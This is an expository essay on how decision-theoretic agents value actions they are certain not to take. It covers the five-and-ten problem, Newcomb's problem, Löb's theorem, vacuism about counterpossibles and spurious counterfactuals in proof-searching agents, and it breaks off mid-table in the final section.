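# How Agents Should Value Situations They Believe Cannot Occur

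## Why an agent must consider actions it cannot take

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In nearly every version, the agent works out how well things would go under each available action and takes the one with the best result. The agent will not take most of these actions, so the theory needs an account of how things would go if it did. This usually worries nobody, but it becomes a puzzle when the agent can work out its own choice beforehand, because it must then value situations that it believes, or can even prove, will never occur.

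The standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem, in which a computer program whose only goal is money must choose between a 5 dollar note and a 10 dollar note. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents it as two short programs, Agent and Universe. Agent outputs either 5 or 10. Universe outputs the payoff, which is 10 if Agent outputs 10 and 5 if Agent outputs 5. Each program can refer to the other's source code, so Agent has complete information about its situation. Since there is also no chance or opponent involved, Agent should clearly take the 10.

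Agent is deterministic, so its code settles its output. If that output is 10, then "Agent outputs 5" is false in the way that "7 is an even number" is false, and no way of running the code could make it true. Yet to have a reason for taking the 10, Agent has to compare it with what it would get by taking the 5. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask more generally what "would happen" if a deterministic procedure that is going to select exactly one action selected a different one. They concede that the question looks ill-defined at first glance.

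Comparing an agent's possible actions looks easy from the outside. Demski and Garrabrant explain that whoever sets the problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the universe, so they can put different programs in the agent's place and compare the payoffs. The agent can't run this experiment because it is already part of the universe, and its output is another fact about that universe.

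People can choose well even when they already know what they will choose. Someone who knows they will take the 10 may imagine something absurd when they consider taking the 5 ("I'd have to be blind!"), but the 5 still looks worse, so they take the 10. A formal agent can have equally absurd expectations about the 10, take the 5 because of them, and never find out that they were wrong. Demski and Garrabrant's point is that choosing the larger of two sums involves some step that nobody knows how to write down. They are not predicting that future machines will fail because they can predict their own actions.

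If actions an agent cannot take did not count as options, a deterministic agent would have only one option and nothing to decide. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, accepts that in one sense of "can", determinism leaves us able to do only what we actually do, but considers that sense irrelevant to decision theory. People who fall out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they think about it, whereas hikers at a junction turn left or right depending on what they believe and want. On Schwarz's account, an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. By that test, Agent can take the 5, since a version of it that preferred small notes would do so. The test determines which actions count as options but not what value Agent should assign to them, because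 the version that prefers small notes is a different program, and Agent needs to know what to expect from its own.

### Contrary to fact, ruled out by belief, ruled out by logic

The values in question are utilities. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome; in the five-and-ten problem it is simply the number of dollars. When outcomes are uncertain the agent uses expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Let passing be worth 100, let studying cost 10 in effort, and let it raise the chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.8. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, against 0.5 × 100 = 50 for not studying. In general:

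EU(a) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of Pr(o if a) × U(o)

Most arguments in decision theory are about what "if" means in Pr(o if a), the probability of outcome o if the agent does a. In evidential decision theory, this is an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of o given the news that the agent does a. In causal decision theory, it is the probability that doing a would cause o. Both definitions give a probability when the agent is undecided, but whether they still do for an action the agent won't take depends on why the agent won't take it.

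Many actions that an agent doesn't take were still possible. A hiker who turned left at a junction might have turned right, and neither logic nor anything the hiker believed on the way there ruled that out. People often talk about what would have happened in such cases.

An agent's beliefs can also rule an action out. A hiker who is completely certain of going left gives "I go right" a probability of zero, which makes it a null event. Going right may still be perfectly possible, as the hiker could be wrong. The trouble is arithmetical. The definition of conditional probability is

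Pr(o given a) = Pr(o and a) / Pr(a)

and when Pr(a) is zero the right-hand side is 0/0. As Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, observe, any accurate enough description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take. The evidential reading then has nothing to offer about any of them.

No real machine is certain of its own hardware, so an agent could give every action at least a small probability. Each action would then have a defined conditional value, but that value could be badly wrong. In a case adapted from the two Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) papers, an agent almost always takes the 5, and would take the 10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so taking the 10 means it is certainly damaged. If repairs cost 8, the conditional value of the 10 is 10 − 8 = 2, which is less than 5, and the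 agent keeps taking the 5. Making the cosmic ray rarer does not help, because its probability cancels out of the fraction that gives the conditional value. Demski and Garrabrant remark that an agent which always makes the same choice for this reason has gone wrong somewhere.

Logical impossibility does not depend on anyone's beliefs. If Agent's code outputs 10, then "this code outputs 5" is a false statement of mathematics, and so is false in every possible circumstance. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that agents have to reason about such impossibilities less often than one might suppose. "My decision procedure picks the 5" can be read as a claim about whichever procedure I turn out to have. On this reading the claim is contingent, because I might have had another procedure. This is the natural reading for people, who cannot inspect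 the procedure they use. An agent has to reason about a logical impossibility only when it is certain which function it computes and supposes that this very function gave a different output. Kocurek allows that a person might reach that certainty after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, whereas a program that can read its own source code has it from the start.

For such a program, the actions that are logically impossible and the actions it believes impossible tend to be the same. The usual theory of rational belief gives every logical truth probability 1. An agent that meets this standard and knows its own code therefore knows which action it will take, and every alternative is a contradiction with probability 0. Real programs fall short of this standard and can be unsure of their output for a while, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that nothing stops them from finding the proof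 later. Here, an impossible action is one that the agent can prove, or is certain, it will not take, and the action's assigned value is the utility that the agent's procedure gives it. The question is what the assigned value should be.

### What follows from a false supposition

We cannot find the value by supposing that Agent outputs 5 and deducing what Universe outputs, because of how classical logic, the logic of ordinary mathematics, defines "if".

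Logicians call that "if" the material conditional. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is equivalent to "not A, or B". This works well in mathematics. "If a number is divisible by 4, it is even" is meant to hold for every number, and it holds for 7 because 7 is not divisible by 4. But the convention fails badly when applied to choices. When Agent outputs 10, "if Agent outputs 5, the payoff is 5" is true, but so are the versions with a payoff of 0 or a million, all because Agent does not output 5.

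Behind this lies the rule known as explosion: from a contradiction, every statement follows. The derivation takes three lines.

1. Agent outputs 5, and Agent does not output 5. (The contradiction.)
2. Agent outputs 5, or the payoff is a million. (From the first half of line 1, as an "or" sentence needs only one true part.)
3. The payoff is a million. (From line 2, as the second half of line 1 rules out its first part.)

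The same argument could prove any other sentence in place of the one about the million. So an agent that has proved "I do not output 5", and then supposes that it does, can start from line 1 and deduce any claim about the payoff. Some logicians reject the step to line 3. The philosopher Graham Priest, in Inference (2021), describes paraconsistent logics, which do without that step and so allow a contradiction without implying every other statement. But if "if A then B" still means "not A, or B", these logics also lose the basic inference from A and "if A then B" to B.

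Conditionals whose "if" part is impossible are called counterpossibles, and people do not treat them all alike. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the hypothesis that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. "If P equalled NP, the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail" seems correct, and would still seem correct after someone proved P = NP false. "If P equalled NP, that cryptography would be perfectly safe" seems wrong. Yet in classical logic, both follow from the false hypothesis. And if the laws of logic must change so that an algorithm can output something other than what it does, we would want to know which laws change, and what else changes with them. Soares and Fallenstein raised that question in 2014, and added that it was not clear the question was even meaningful.

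### Agents that search for proofs

To show exactly how an agent can reason wrongly about an impossible action, we need an agent simple enough to prove theorems about. One such agent is a proof-based agent, a program that searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take action a, the utility is u". It then takes the action for which it has proved the highest utility.

The proofs must be written in a specific formal system, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. PA has axioms about zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction, and it uses the rules of classical logic. A sentence is provable in PA if it can be derived from the axioms in a finite number of steps. PA can be used to reason about programs and proofs because both are strings of symbols, and any string can be encoded as a number. Kurt Gödel used this encoding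 in 1931 to show that a theory of arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. "Agent outputs 10" and "PA proves that Agent outputs 10" can therefore both be written as statements about whole numbers and used in PA proofs.

Such a theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound theory must be consistent, since a contradiction is never true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives an example in its exercises. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the axiom "PA proves a contradiction" to PA therefore gives a consistent theory that proves a falsehood.

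A proof-based agent can prove misleading statements about actions it does not take, even if its theory is sound. Nearly everyone believes PA is sound, so an agent that uses it will not prove anything false. But "If I take the 5, the payoff is a million" is true whenever the agent does not take the 5, so a sound theory could prove it.

### Löb's theorem

When the agent's action depends on which proofs it finds, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 creates a further complication. The logician Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Löb's theorem, a more general result, implies that it is.

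*If PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P.*

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only for sentences P that it already proves. This is surprising because, if PA is sound, the statement is true for every sentence P.

The proof needs three facts about provability, all of which hold for PA:

- If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable.
- PA proves that whenever "if X then Y" and X are both provable, Y is provable.
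- PA proves that whenever X is provable, it is provable that X is provable.

It also needs a self-referential sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Gödel's methods let us construct such an S for any P. We now assume that PA proves "if P is provable, then P", and reason inside PA.

Suppose that S is provable. Since S is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P", that conditional is provable too. By the third fact, "S is provable" is also provable. By the second fact, these two together imply that P is provable, so by the assumption P is true. PA therefore proves that if S is provable, then P. This conditional is equivalent to S, so PA proves S. By the first fact, PA also proves that S is provable, and from this and the conditional it derives P.

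Löb's argument closely follows an old paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then, by what it states, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is exactly what the sentence states, so it is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. The usual diagnosis is that "true" cannot satisfy the rules this reasoning needs. "Provable in PA" does satisfy the rules Löb's argument needs, so his argument proves a theorem instead of producing a paradox.

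Löb's theorem matters for agents because they can make sentences true by proving them. Suppose a program will do something as soon as it finds a proof of P, and suppose that doing it would make P true. If PA can verify all this, PA proves "if P is provable, then P", and by Löb's theorem it proves P outright. The argument works even if P is bad for the agent, and a proof-based agent can come to take the 5 in this way. Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to the theorem to explain why so many MIRI papers cite it. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes the reason by saying that the theorem "illustrates the basic kind of self-reference involved" when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

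### Newcomb's problem

Everyone agrees on the right answer to the five-and-ten problem, but not on the answer to Newcomb's problem, where the disagreement can depend on the value of something that cannot happen. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers.

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A highly reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

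| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes is better by 1,000. The boxes are already filled and nothing the agent does now will change them, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each prediction conditional on the agent's choice. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one box.

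Suppose next that the predictor is perfect because it runs the agent's own code. The table cells with 0 and 1,001,000 are now contradictions, because a single program cannot give two different outputs. Some theorists conclude that the agent is choosing only between a million and a thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists reply that the agent who takes one box is certain to get the million, but would still have done better by taking both.

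A program that has proved it takes one box in Newcomb's problem can imagine the impossible action of taking both in two ways. If its output changes while the predictor's copy of the same code still forecasts one box, taking both is worth 1,001,000 and the program is making a mistake by taking one. If the output changes wherever the code runs, taking both is worth 1,000 and the program is choosing well. Both suppositions contradict the same fact of arithmetic, and since anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), either payoff could be deduced. Soares and Fallenstein favour changing the output everywhere, but in 2015 they knew of no formal method for evaluating such suppositions that would work for decision theory.

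Philosophers and logicians have proposed several ways to value an impossible action. One answer is that impossible situations have no value of their own, because every conditional about them is trivially true. Another is to assign the value by a rule and judge the rule by how the agent then behaves. For instance, once the agent has proved that it will not take an action, the rule might treat that action as the best one available, or as the worst. A third view rejects both answers and holds that impossible situations have their own consequences, which fix their value. On this view, a program that output 5 would get 5 dollars and not a million. The fourth answer is to avoid the question by building or describing the agent so that it never has to value an action it has already ruled out.

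## The view that an impossible situation has no value of its own

According to philosophers' standard theory of counterfactuals (sentences about what would have happened if things had gone differently), every counterfactual about an impossible situation is true. Counterfactuals therefore cannot single out one payoff as the right one to expect in such a situation. Decision theorists reached much the same position without discussing conditionals, since their theories leave open the value of anything the agent is certain will not happen.

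### The closest possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker published the standard theory of counterfactuals in 1968, and David Lewis published a variant in 1973. Both use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Berto, French and colleagues use the example "If it hadn't snowed last night, John's train wouldn't have been late" in *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (2017). This sentence is true if John's train is on time in all the possible worlds where it didn't snow last night but which otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual world. It is false if the train is late in any of them. Context helps determine which differences count.

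When the "if" part is impossible, there are no worlds where it is true, so whatever follows it holds in all of them. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* illustrates this with an office that has no zebras, where it is trivially true that all the zebras in the office are wearing pants. Lewis suggested that one might respond to an impossible supposition with a shrug: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" Stalnaker added a single "absurd world" where every sentence is true, which has the same effect. The result is vacuism, the view that every counterpossible is trivially true.

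The theory handles the snow and train examples better than the material conditional does, but it gives the same useless results for an Agent that outputs 10, because it makes "if Agent output 5, it would get x" true for every sum of money x. Calling all these sentences false instead, which Kocurek calls absurdism, would not help, because that also treats every payoff alike.

Vacuism sounds wrong in many cases. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which mathematicians later proved impossible. Daniel Nolan's well-known example is the claim that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. This seems false, since the children would never have heard of his success, but under vacuism it is true. Non-vacuists hold that it is false, and usually add impossible worlds to the theory to get that result.

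### Williamson's case for vacuism

The philosopher Timothy Williamson gives the fullest defence of vacuism in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, and begins by appealing to simplicity. A counterfactual concerns only what would hold if its "if" part held, so its truth should depend only on the worlds where that part is true. The "if" part of a counterpossible is true in no world, so nothing could make one counterpossible true and another false. They must be all true or all false, and since "if A were so, A would be so" is true whatever A is, they are all true.

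Vacuism does not make counterpossibles useless, either. On Williamson's view, "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true because the theorem is true. Andrew Wiles still could not have shortened his proof by citing that sentence, since nobody could know it was true until the theorem had been proved.

The simple theory relies on the principle that if A would bring about B, it would also bring about everything B logically implies. In classical logic one contradiction implies every other, so the principle commits us to saying that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining. Berto and colleagues reject the principle, but only for impossible suppositions. They can keep it for possible ones, provided that every possible world counts as closer than any impossible one. Williamson finds this sort of division suspicious, and asks how speakers could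 have come to use a conditional that behaves so differently on the rare occasions when its "if" part is impossible. *Classical counterpossibles*, a later paper, describes some middle positions. Two of its four theories allow vacuous truth only where the "if" part is inconceivable as well as impossible, so they don't allow it for conditionals about a program printing a 5, which is easy to conceive of.

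Mathematics gives vacuists better evidence. To prove that there is no largest prime, suppose that p is the largest, and let p! be the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p. Dividing p! + 1 by any number from 2 to p leaves a remainder of 1. So if p were the largest prime, no prime smaller than p! + 1 would divide it, and p! + 1 would be prime. But p! + 1 is bigger than p, so if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would not be prime. Both conditionals are counterpossibles, both seem correct, and together they refute the supposition. Williamson argues that non-vacuists will struggle to count them as true. Their impossible worlds need not obey the rules of deduction, which non-vacuists allow so that other counterpossibles can be false.

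The same kind of reasoning can overturn a firm first impression. Someone who answered "11" when asked for 5 + 7 seems right to say "if 5 + 7 were 13, I would still have got it wrong". Williamson replies that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1, so someone with 0 right answers would have 1. Berto and colleagues respond that context settles which facts we hold fixed. We hold ordinary arithmetic fixed in a proof about primes, and the proof's conditionals are true. We have no reason to do so when discussing a quiz, because supposing that 5 + 7 is 13 already contradicts the arithmetic that Williamson's twelve steps depend on.

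This reply is reasonable, but it needs evidence that context does shift in this way, and Williamson notes that it is hard to hear the argument about primes as unsound in any context. Vacuists also have something to explain. Kocurek points out that they must say how a trivially true sentence can convey a step in a proof, where writers are supposed to say literally what they mean. In *The necessity of mathematics*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020) use the role of counterfactuals in proofs to argue that mathematics is committed to its own necessity. *Counterfactual Logic and the Necessity of Mathematics* objects that their assumptions reduce the counterfactual to the material conditional.

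Williamson also argues from names that refer to the same thing. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus. If a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it stayed on course, it would have hit Phosphorus, since the counterfactual is about the planet, whatever people call it. Non-vacuists have to deny that swapping such names always preserves truth. They want "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus" to be false, but swapping one name turns it into the obvious truth "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus". Berto and colleagues accept that swaps can fail, and explain the rocket case by an unstated premise that the rocket could have stayed on course. Kocurek adds that a sentence's truth may depend on which name it uses even if the sentence is not about names.

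### Why false counterpossibles seem false

If vacuism is right, we need an explanation of why the sentence about Hobbes and the children seems false. Williamson proposes that people judge a conditional by supposing its first part and then asking whether they accept the second. This leads them to follow a rule of thumb: if they accept "if A, then B", they reject "if A, then not B". The rule works whenever A is possible, but when A is impossible it leads people to reject a truth. We imagine Hobbes alone in his room, without considering that the circle cannot be squared, conclude that the children would not have cared, and so reject the claim that they would. Williamson thinks people make a similar mistake when they deny that every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs, which is true if Oxford has no dolphins.

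Berto and colleagues find two kinds of case that the rule does not fit. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" seems true, and so does the version ending "it would not be raining", though people following the rule would reject one of them. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" seems false, and so does the version ending "it would not be Tuesday", though under the rule people reject a conditional only if they have accepted its opposite. Berto and colleagues also call the rule ad hoc, supported only by the judgements it is meant to explain away. That criticism is too harsh, since Williamson cites psychological experiments in which people treated pairs of opposite conditionals as inconsistent, but the Tuesday sentences are a problem for the rule.

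Two later papers change the rule. Dohrn's *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles* starts from a computer science case that Matthias Jenny had raised against vacuism. No algorithm can decide which formulas of first-order logic are valid, which programs halt, or which statements of arithmetic are true. Yet it seems true that if an algorithm could decide validity, one could also decide halting, and false that one could also decide arithmetical truth. Jenny argued that computability theorists depend on the first claim being true and the second false when they say that one problem reduces to another. Dohrn, who is undecided about vacuism, replies that they need the claims only to seem true and false, and offers a test that produces those impressions. We accept "if A, then B" when a sound argument by the standards of the field leads from A to B without using any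 information about whether A is possible. We reject it when such an argument leads to "not B" and none leads to B. This test accepts both sentences about rain but neither accepts nor rejects the one about Tuesday.

Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, observes that the rule of thumb tacitly assumes that people never accept two inconsistent statements under one supposition. They do when the supposition is itself inconsistent. For example, anyone who supposes that a figure is a round square accepts that it is round and that it is square. The assumption also causes trouble for Williamson's claim that a necessary truth is one that would hold whatever were the case. To check whether Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus, we would have to suppose, among other things, that Hesperus is not Phosphorus. Under that supposition we would reject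 "Hesperus is Phosphorus", and so judge that it is not necessary. Every necessary truth would fail in the same way. Torza therefore restricts the rule to consistent suppositions, so that it need not lead to mistakes about counterpossibles, even if vacuism is true.

Torza's restriction removes part of the explanation that vacuists wanted. Someone who knows that squaring the circle is impossible now has no rule for rejecting the sentence about the children, yet Kocurek notes that many philosophers who know this still judge such sentences false. Kocurek's survey finds the whole dispute inconclusive, and neither Dohrn's test nor Torza's restriction settles it. If vacuism is true, an agent cannot use facts about what would happen to determine the value of an impossible action.

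### Events that make no difference to any choice

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage showed how to work out an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences. He defines an act as a list that gives a consequence for every state the world might be in. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in what happens when that event occurs. For example, a gambler who is certain that a tossed coin will not turn into a frog would be indifferent between two bets that differ only in what they pay if it does.

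| | Heads | Tails | The coin turns into a frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | win 10 | win 0 | win 1,000,000 |
| Second bet | win 10 | win 0 | lose 1,000,000 |

With a fair coin, each bet is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, plus zero times whatever the last column is worth. The gambler ranks the bets equally, and would still do so if we swapped the entries in the last column. No choice between bets could show how the gambler values anything in the frog event, or whether the gambler values things there at all. One of Savage's axioms requires agents to rank consequences the same way whichever event occurs, but it makes an exception for null events.

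This gap in the theory is harmless as long as the event is outside the agent's control. Any finite value in the column for the coin turning into a frog is multiplied by a probability of zero, so it adds nothing to either bet. Two gamblers could fill in that column quite differently and still agree about every bet. One of them may end up much richer if the coin does turn into a frog, but neither had any reason to prepare for it.

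### The value of an act with probability zero

Savage's acts are not themselves events, so an agent need not have a probability for its own choice. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* drops this separation. In Jeffrey's theory acts are propositions that the agent can make true, and the agent ranks them along with all other propositions, according to how welcome the news of each would be. Skyrms (1990) states the value of a proposition P as follows, where the Qs are alternatives of which exactly one is true:

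V(P) = the sum, over all Q, of Pr(Q given P) × V(Q and P)

It follows that when A and B cannot both be true, the value of "A or B" is the average of their values weighted by their probabilities:

V(A or B) = (Pr(A) × V(A) + Pr(B) × V(B)) / (Pr(A) + Pr(B))

Let A be "it rains", with probability 0.3 and value 20, and let B be the contradiction "7 is even", with probability 0 and an unknown value x. "It rains or 7 is even" is logically equivalent to "it rains", so it should also have value 20. The formula gives (0.3 × 20 + 0 × x) / (0.3 + 0) = 20, whatever x is. The probabilities and values the agent assigns to rain, or to any other proposition, therefore don't constrain x. We can't compute x from the contradiction alone either, because that gives (0 + 0) / (0 + 0), which is undefined. Jeffrey's theory therefore leaves the impossible proposition out of the ranking.

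The same problem arises for an act that the agent is certain not to take. Suppose taking the 5 dollar note always gives the agent 5 dollars.

| Probability of taking the 5 | Probability × payoff | Value of taking the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 / 0.001 = 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 / 0, undefined |

The theory gives no reason to carry the 5 down into the last row. The value an act approaches as its probability falls to zero depends on how the agent would come to take the act, and at probability zero the theory contains no information about that. In the cosmic-ray case, taking the 10 kept a value of only 2 however rare the ray became, because the agent would take the 10 only when damaged.

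Some conditional probabilities have an obvious value even when the condition has probability zero. If a number is chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the probability that it is exactly one half is zero, yet given that it is one half, it is certainly below 0.7. Hájek calls the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio "mute" about such cases and argues that the conditional probabilities may still be well defined. Some theorists therefore treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division.

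That helps with actions that are possible but have probability zero, like the hiker's turn to the right. Williamson explains why it does not help with contradictions. If A entails B, the probability of B given A should be 1. A contradiction entails both B and "not B", so each should have probability 1 given the contradiction, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Kocurek thinks that an agent can avoid this conflict by letting "not" change its meaning inside the supposition while the laws of probability keep the ordinary "not". The agent can then keep its probabilities consistent, but it still needs a way to choose which new meanings to consider.

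### When the null event is the agent's own action

The frog event's arbitrary value was harmless because it was always multiplied by zero. But when an agent compares its actions, it doesn't multiply each action's value by the probability of taking it, so allowing any value for an impossible action allows any choice. For example, an agent in the five-and-ten problem might be certain which note it will take, value that note correctly, and give the other an arbitrary value.

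| The agent is certain it will take | Value filled in for the other note | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| the 10 | 0 | the 10, as expected |
| the 10 | 1,000 | the 5, contrary to its belief |
| the 5 | 0 | the 5, as expected |
| the 5 | 1,000 | the 10, contrary to its belief |

Jeffrey's axioms permit every row. In the third row the agent takes the worse note, and its belief about itself comes true.

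A programmer who leaves the value of an impossible situation undefined still determines what the agent does, but less visibly. In standard computer arithmetic, 0 / 0 yields a special result called "not a number", and any test of whether it is greater or smaller than something is false. A simple program might start with the first of two actions on its list and switch only if the second has a greater value. If either value is "not a number", the program never switches, so it takes whichever action the programmer listed first.

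Vacuism gives an equally arbitrary result when combined with the common version of causal decision theory that weights each outcome by the probability of "if I did this, I would get that". A vacuist agent certain of taking the 10 must give probability 1 to both "if I took the 5, I would get 5" and "if I took the 5, I would get 10". The 5 then has a value of 1 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 15, which is more than the 10 is worth. If the agent also lists a loss of 100 among the conceivable outcomes, the value falls to −85.

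Savage's theory seems to avoid this problem, since it assigns taking the 5 an outcome of 5 dollars, and the act keeps that value even if the agent will never take it. But an agent inside the problem must assign the outcomes itself, by working out what would follow from each act. Null events cause trouble here too. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a program that has proved it will take one box knows that the predictor expected one box. "The predictor expected both boxes" is now a null event, so that column of the payoff table no longer affects the choice. The remaining column favours taking both boxes, contrary to what the program has proved.

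A vacuist can fairly reply that none of this refutes vacuism, which is a claim about truth. The agent could choose by something other than the truth of counterpossibles, such as Dohrn's test. Suppose that Agent outputs 5. Universe's rule of paying 5 for an output of 5 holds whether or not the supposition is true, so the payoff is 5. The argument for a million also relies on the fact that Agent outputs 10, which does not hold independently of the supposition. The test therefore gives the sensible value even if every counterpossible is true. To apply it in Newcomb's problem, however, the agent must know whether the contents of the opaque box are independent of its choice, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about that.

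## How a proof-searching agent rejects the better action

A programmer could set this dispute aside, have Agent use the material conditional, and add no special rule for actions that it can prove it won't take. The result is the simplest proof-based agent, which searches until it has proved some utility for every action and then takes the action with the highest proved utility. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) takes this design from the programmer Vladimir Slepnev. UDT is updateless decision theory, developed for cases like Newcomb's problem, where the outcome can depend on what the agent's algorithm outputs as well as on what its action causes.

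In the five-and-ten problem, PA has short, obvious proofs of "if Agent takes the 5, it gets 5" and "if Agent takes the 10, it gets 10." These follow from Universe's code, whatever Agent's code looks like. If Agent finds both proofs, it takes the 10.

Agent stops after some number of steps, so a proof in PA can also trace those steps, show that Agent does not take the other note, and derive any payoff for taking it. The resulting sentences are spurious counterfactuals, proved claims about an action's result that hold only because the agent does not take the action. Agent won't find this proof before it chooses because, as a commenter on *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) explains, a proof that traces the agent's whole run is too long for the agent to reach during that run. But Löb's theorem gives a shorter way to prove the same sentences.

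### A valid argument for taking the 5

PA proves all nine lines of Benson-Tilsen's derivation, given certain information about the order in which Agent searches. Lines 3 and 7 require that information.

1. If Agent takes the 5, it gets 5. (This follows from Universe's code.)
2. Line 1 is provable.
3. Agent finds a proof of line 1. (*Needs the search order.*)
4. If "Agent takes the 5" is provable, then it is provable. (This is trivial, but the next lines build on it.)
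5. If "Agent takes the 5" is provable, then so is "Agent does not take the 10". (Agent takes only one note.)
6. If "Agent takes the 5" is provable, then so is "if Agent takes the 10, it gets 0". (A material conditional is true when its first part is false.)
7. If "Agent takes the 5" is provable, then Agent finds a proof that it gets 0 if it takes the 10. (*Needs the search order.*)
8. If "Agent takes the 5" is provable, then Agent takes the 5. (By lines 3 and 7, Agent is comparing 5 with 0.)
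9. Agent takes the 5. (This follows from line 8 by Löb's theorem.)

Lines 4 to 8 show that Agent would take the 5 if there were a proof that it takes the 5, without assuming that it does. Löb's theorem turns that conditional result into the unconditional statement in line 9. Since PA is sound, Agent does take the 5.

Everything PA has proved here is true. "If Agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is true because Agent does not take the 10, which makes the first part false. Agent turns down the 10 because PA proved this claim, so the claim is self-fulfilling. It would have been false if Agent had ignored it and taken the 10. Slepnev describes this effect in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) and adds that the bigger problem is that we can't say exactly what separates a "silly" counterfactual from a "serious" one.

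The 0 in line 6 could be any sum below 5, but not a million. If Agent found a proof that the 10 pays a million, it would take the 10 and get 10, so PA would have proved something false. The proofs of a sound theory can therefore mislead this agent only by making the better action look worse than it is.

Checking that an agent's beliefs are true won't catch the error. A commenter on Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) illustrates this with probabilities. In the example, an agent gets 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for any other action, but it assigns 99 per cent probability to both "if I take action 1, I get 1" and "if I take action 2, I get 5". It therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1, so the agent would score very well on a test that penalizes assigning probability to false statements.

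### Why the order of the search matters

Lines 3 and 7 assume that if a proof exists, Agent finds it, which is not always justified. Universe's code guarantees a proof that the 10 pays 10, and an agent that stops at the first proof for each action might find that one first. Line 7 works only if PA can prove that, if there is a proof that the 10 pays 0, Agent will find it before any proof that the 10 pays something else.

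Benson-Tilsen points out that the argument must fail without this information. If lines 3 and 7 held for every agent, we could swap the two notes throughout and prove that Agent takes the 10. PA would then prove that Agent takes both notes and that it takes only one, a contradiction.

The same dependence on order appears in Newcomb's problem. PA can prove that taking one box pays 1,000,000 and that taking both pays 1,000, using only the code that describes the boxes. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir Nesov, 2012) imagines a contrived proof system that instead begins its list of theorems with "if I take one box, I get 0" and "if I take both, I get 1,000". An agent that acts on the first claims it finds takes both boxes, which makes both claims true. Nesov concludes that a proof system must not only be correct but also produce its theorems in a sufficiently "natural"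 order.

Benson-Tilsen removes the doubt about what the agent will find by giving it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that immediately determines whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in order and keeps the first one that the oracle confirms PA can prove. A proof now exists exactly when the agent finds it, and the order of each list is part of the agent's code, which proofs in PA can use. The model gives these results for the two notes.

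| First payoff tested for the 10 | First payoff tested for the 5 | If the values tie, Agent takes | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | either note | the 10 |
| 0 | 5 | either note | the 5 |
| 0 | 0 | the 10 | the 10 |
| 0 | 0 | the 5 | the 5 |

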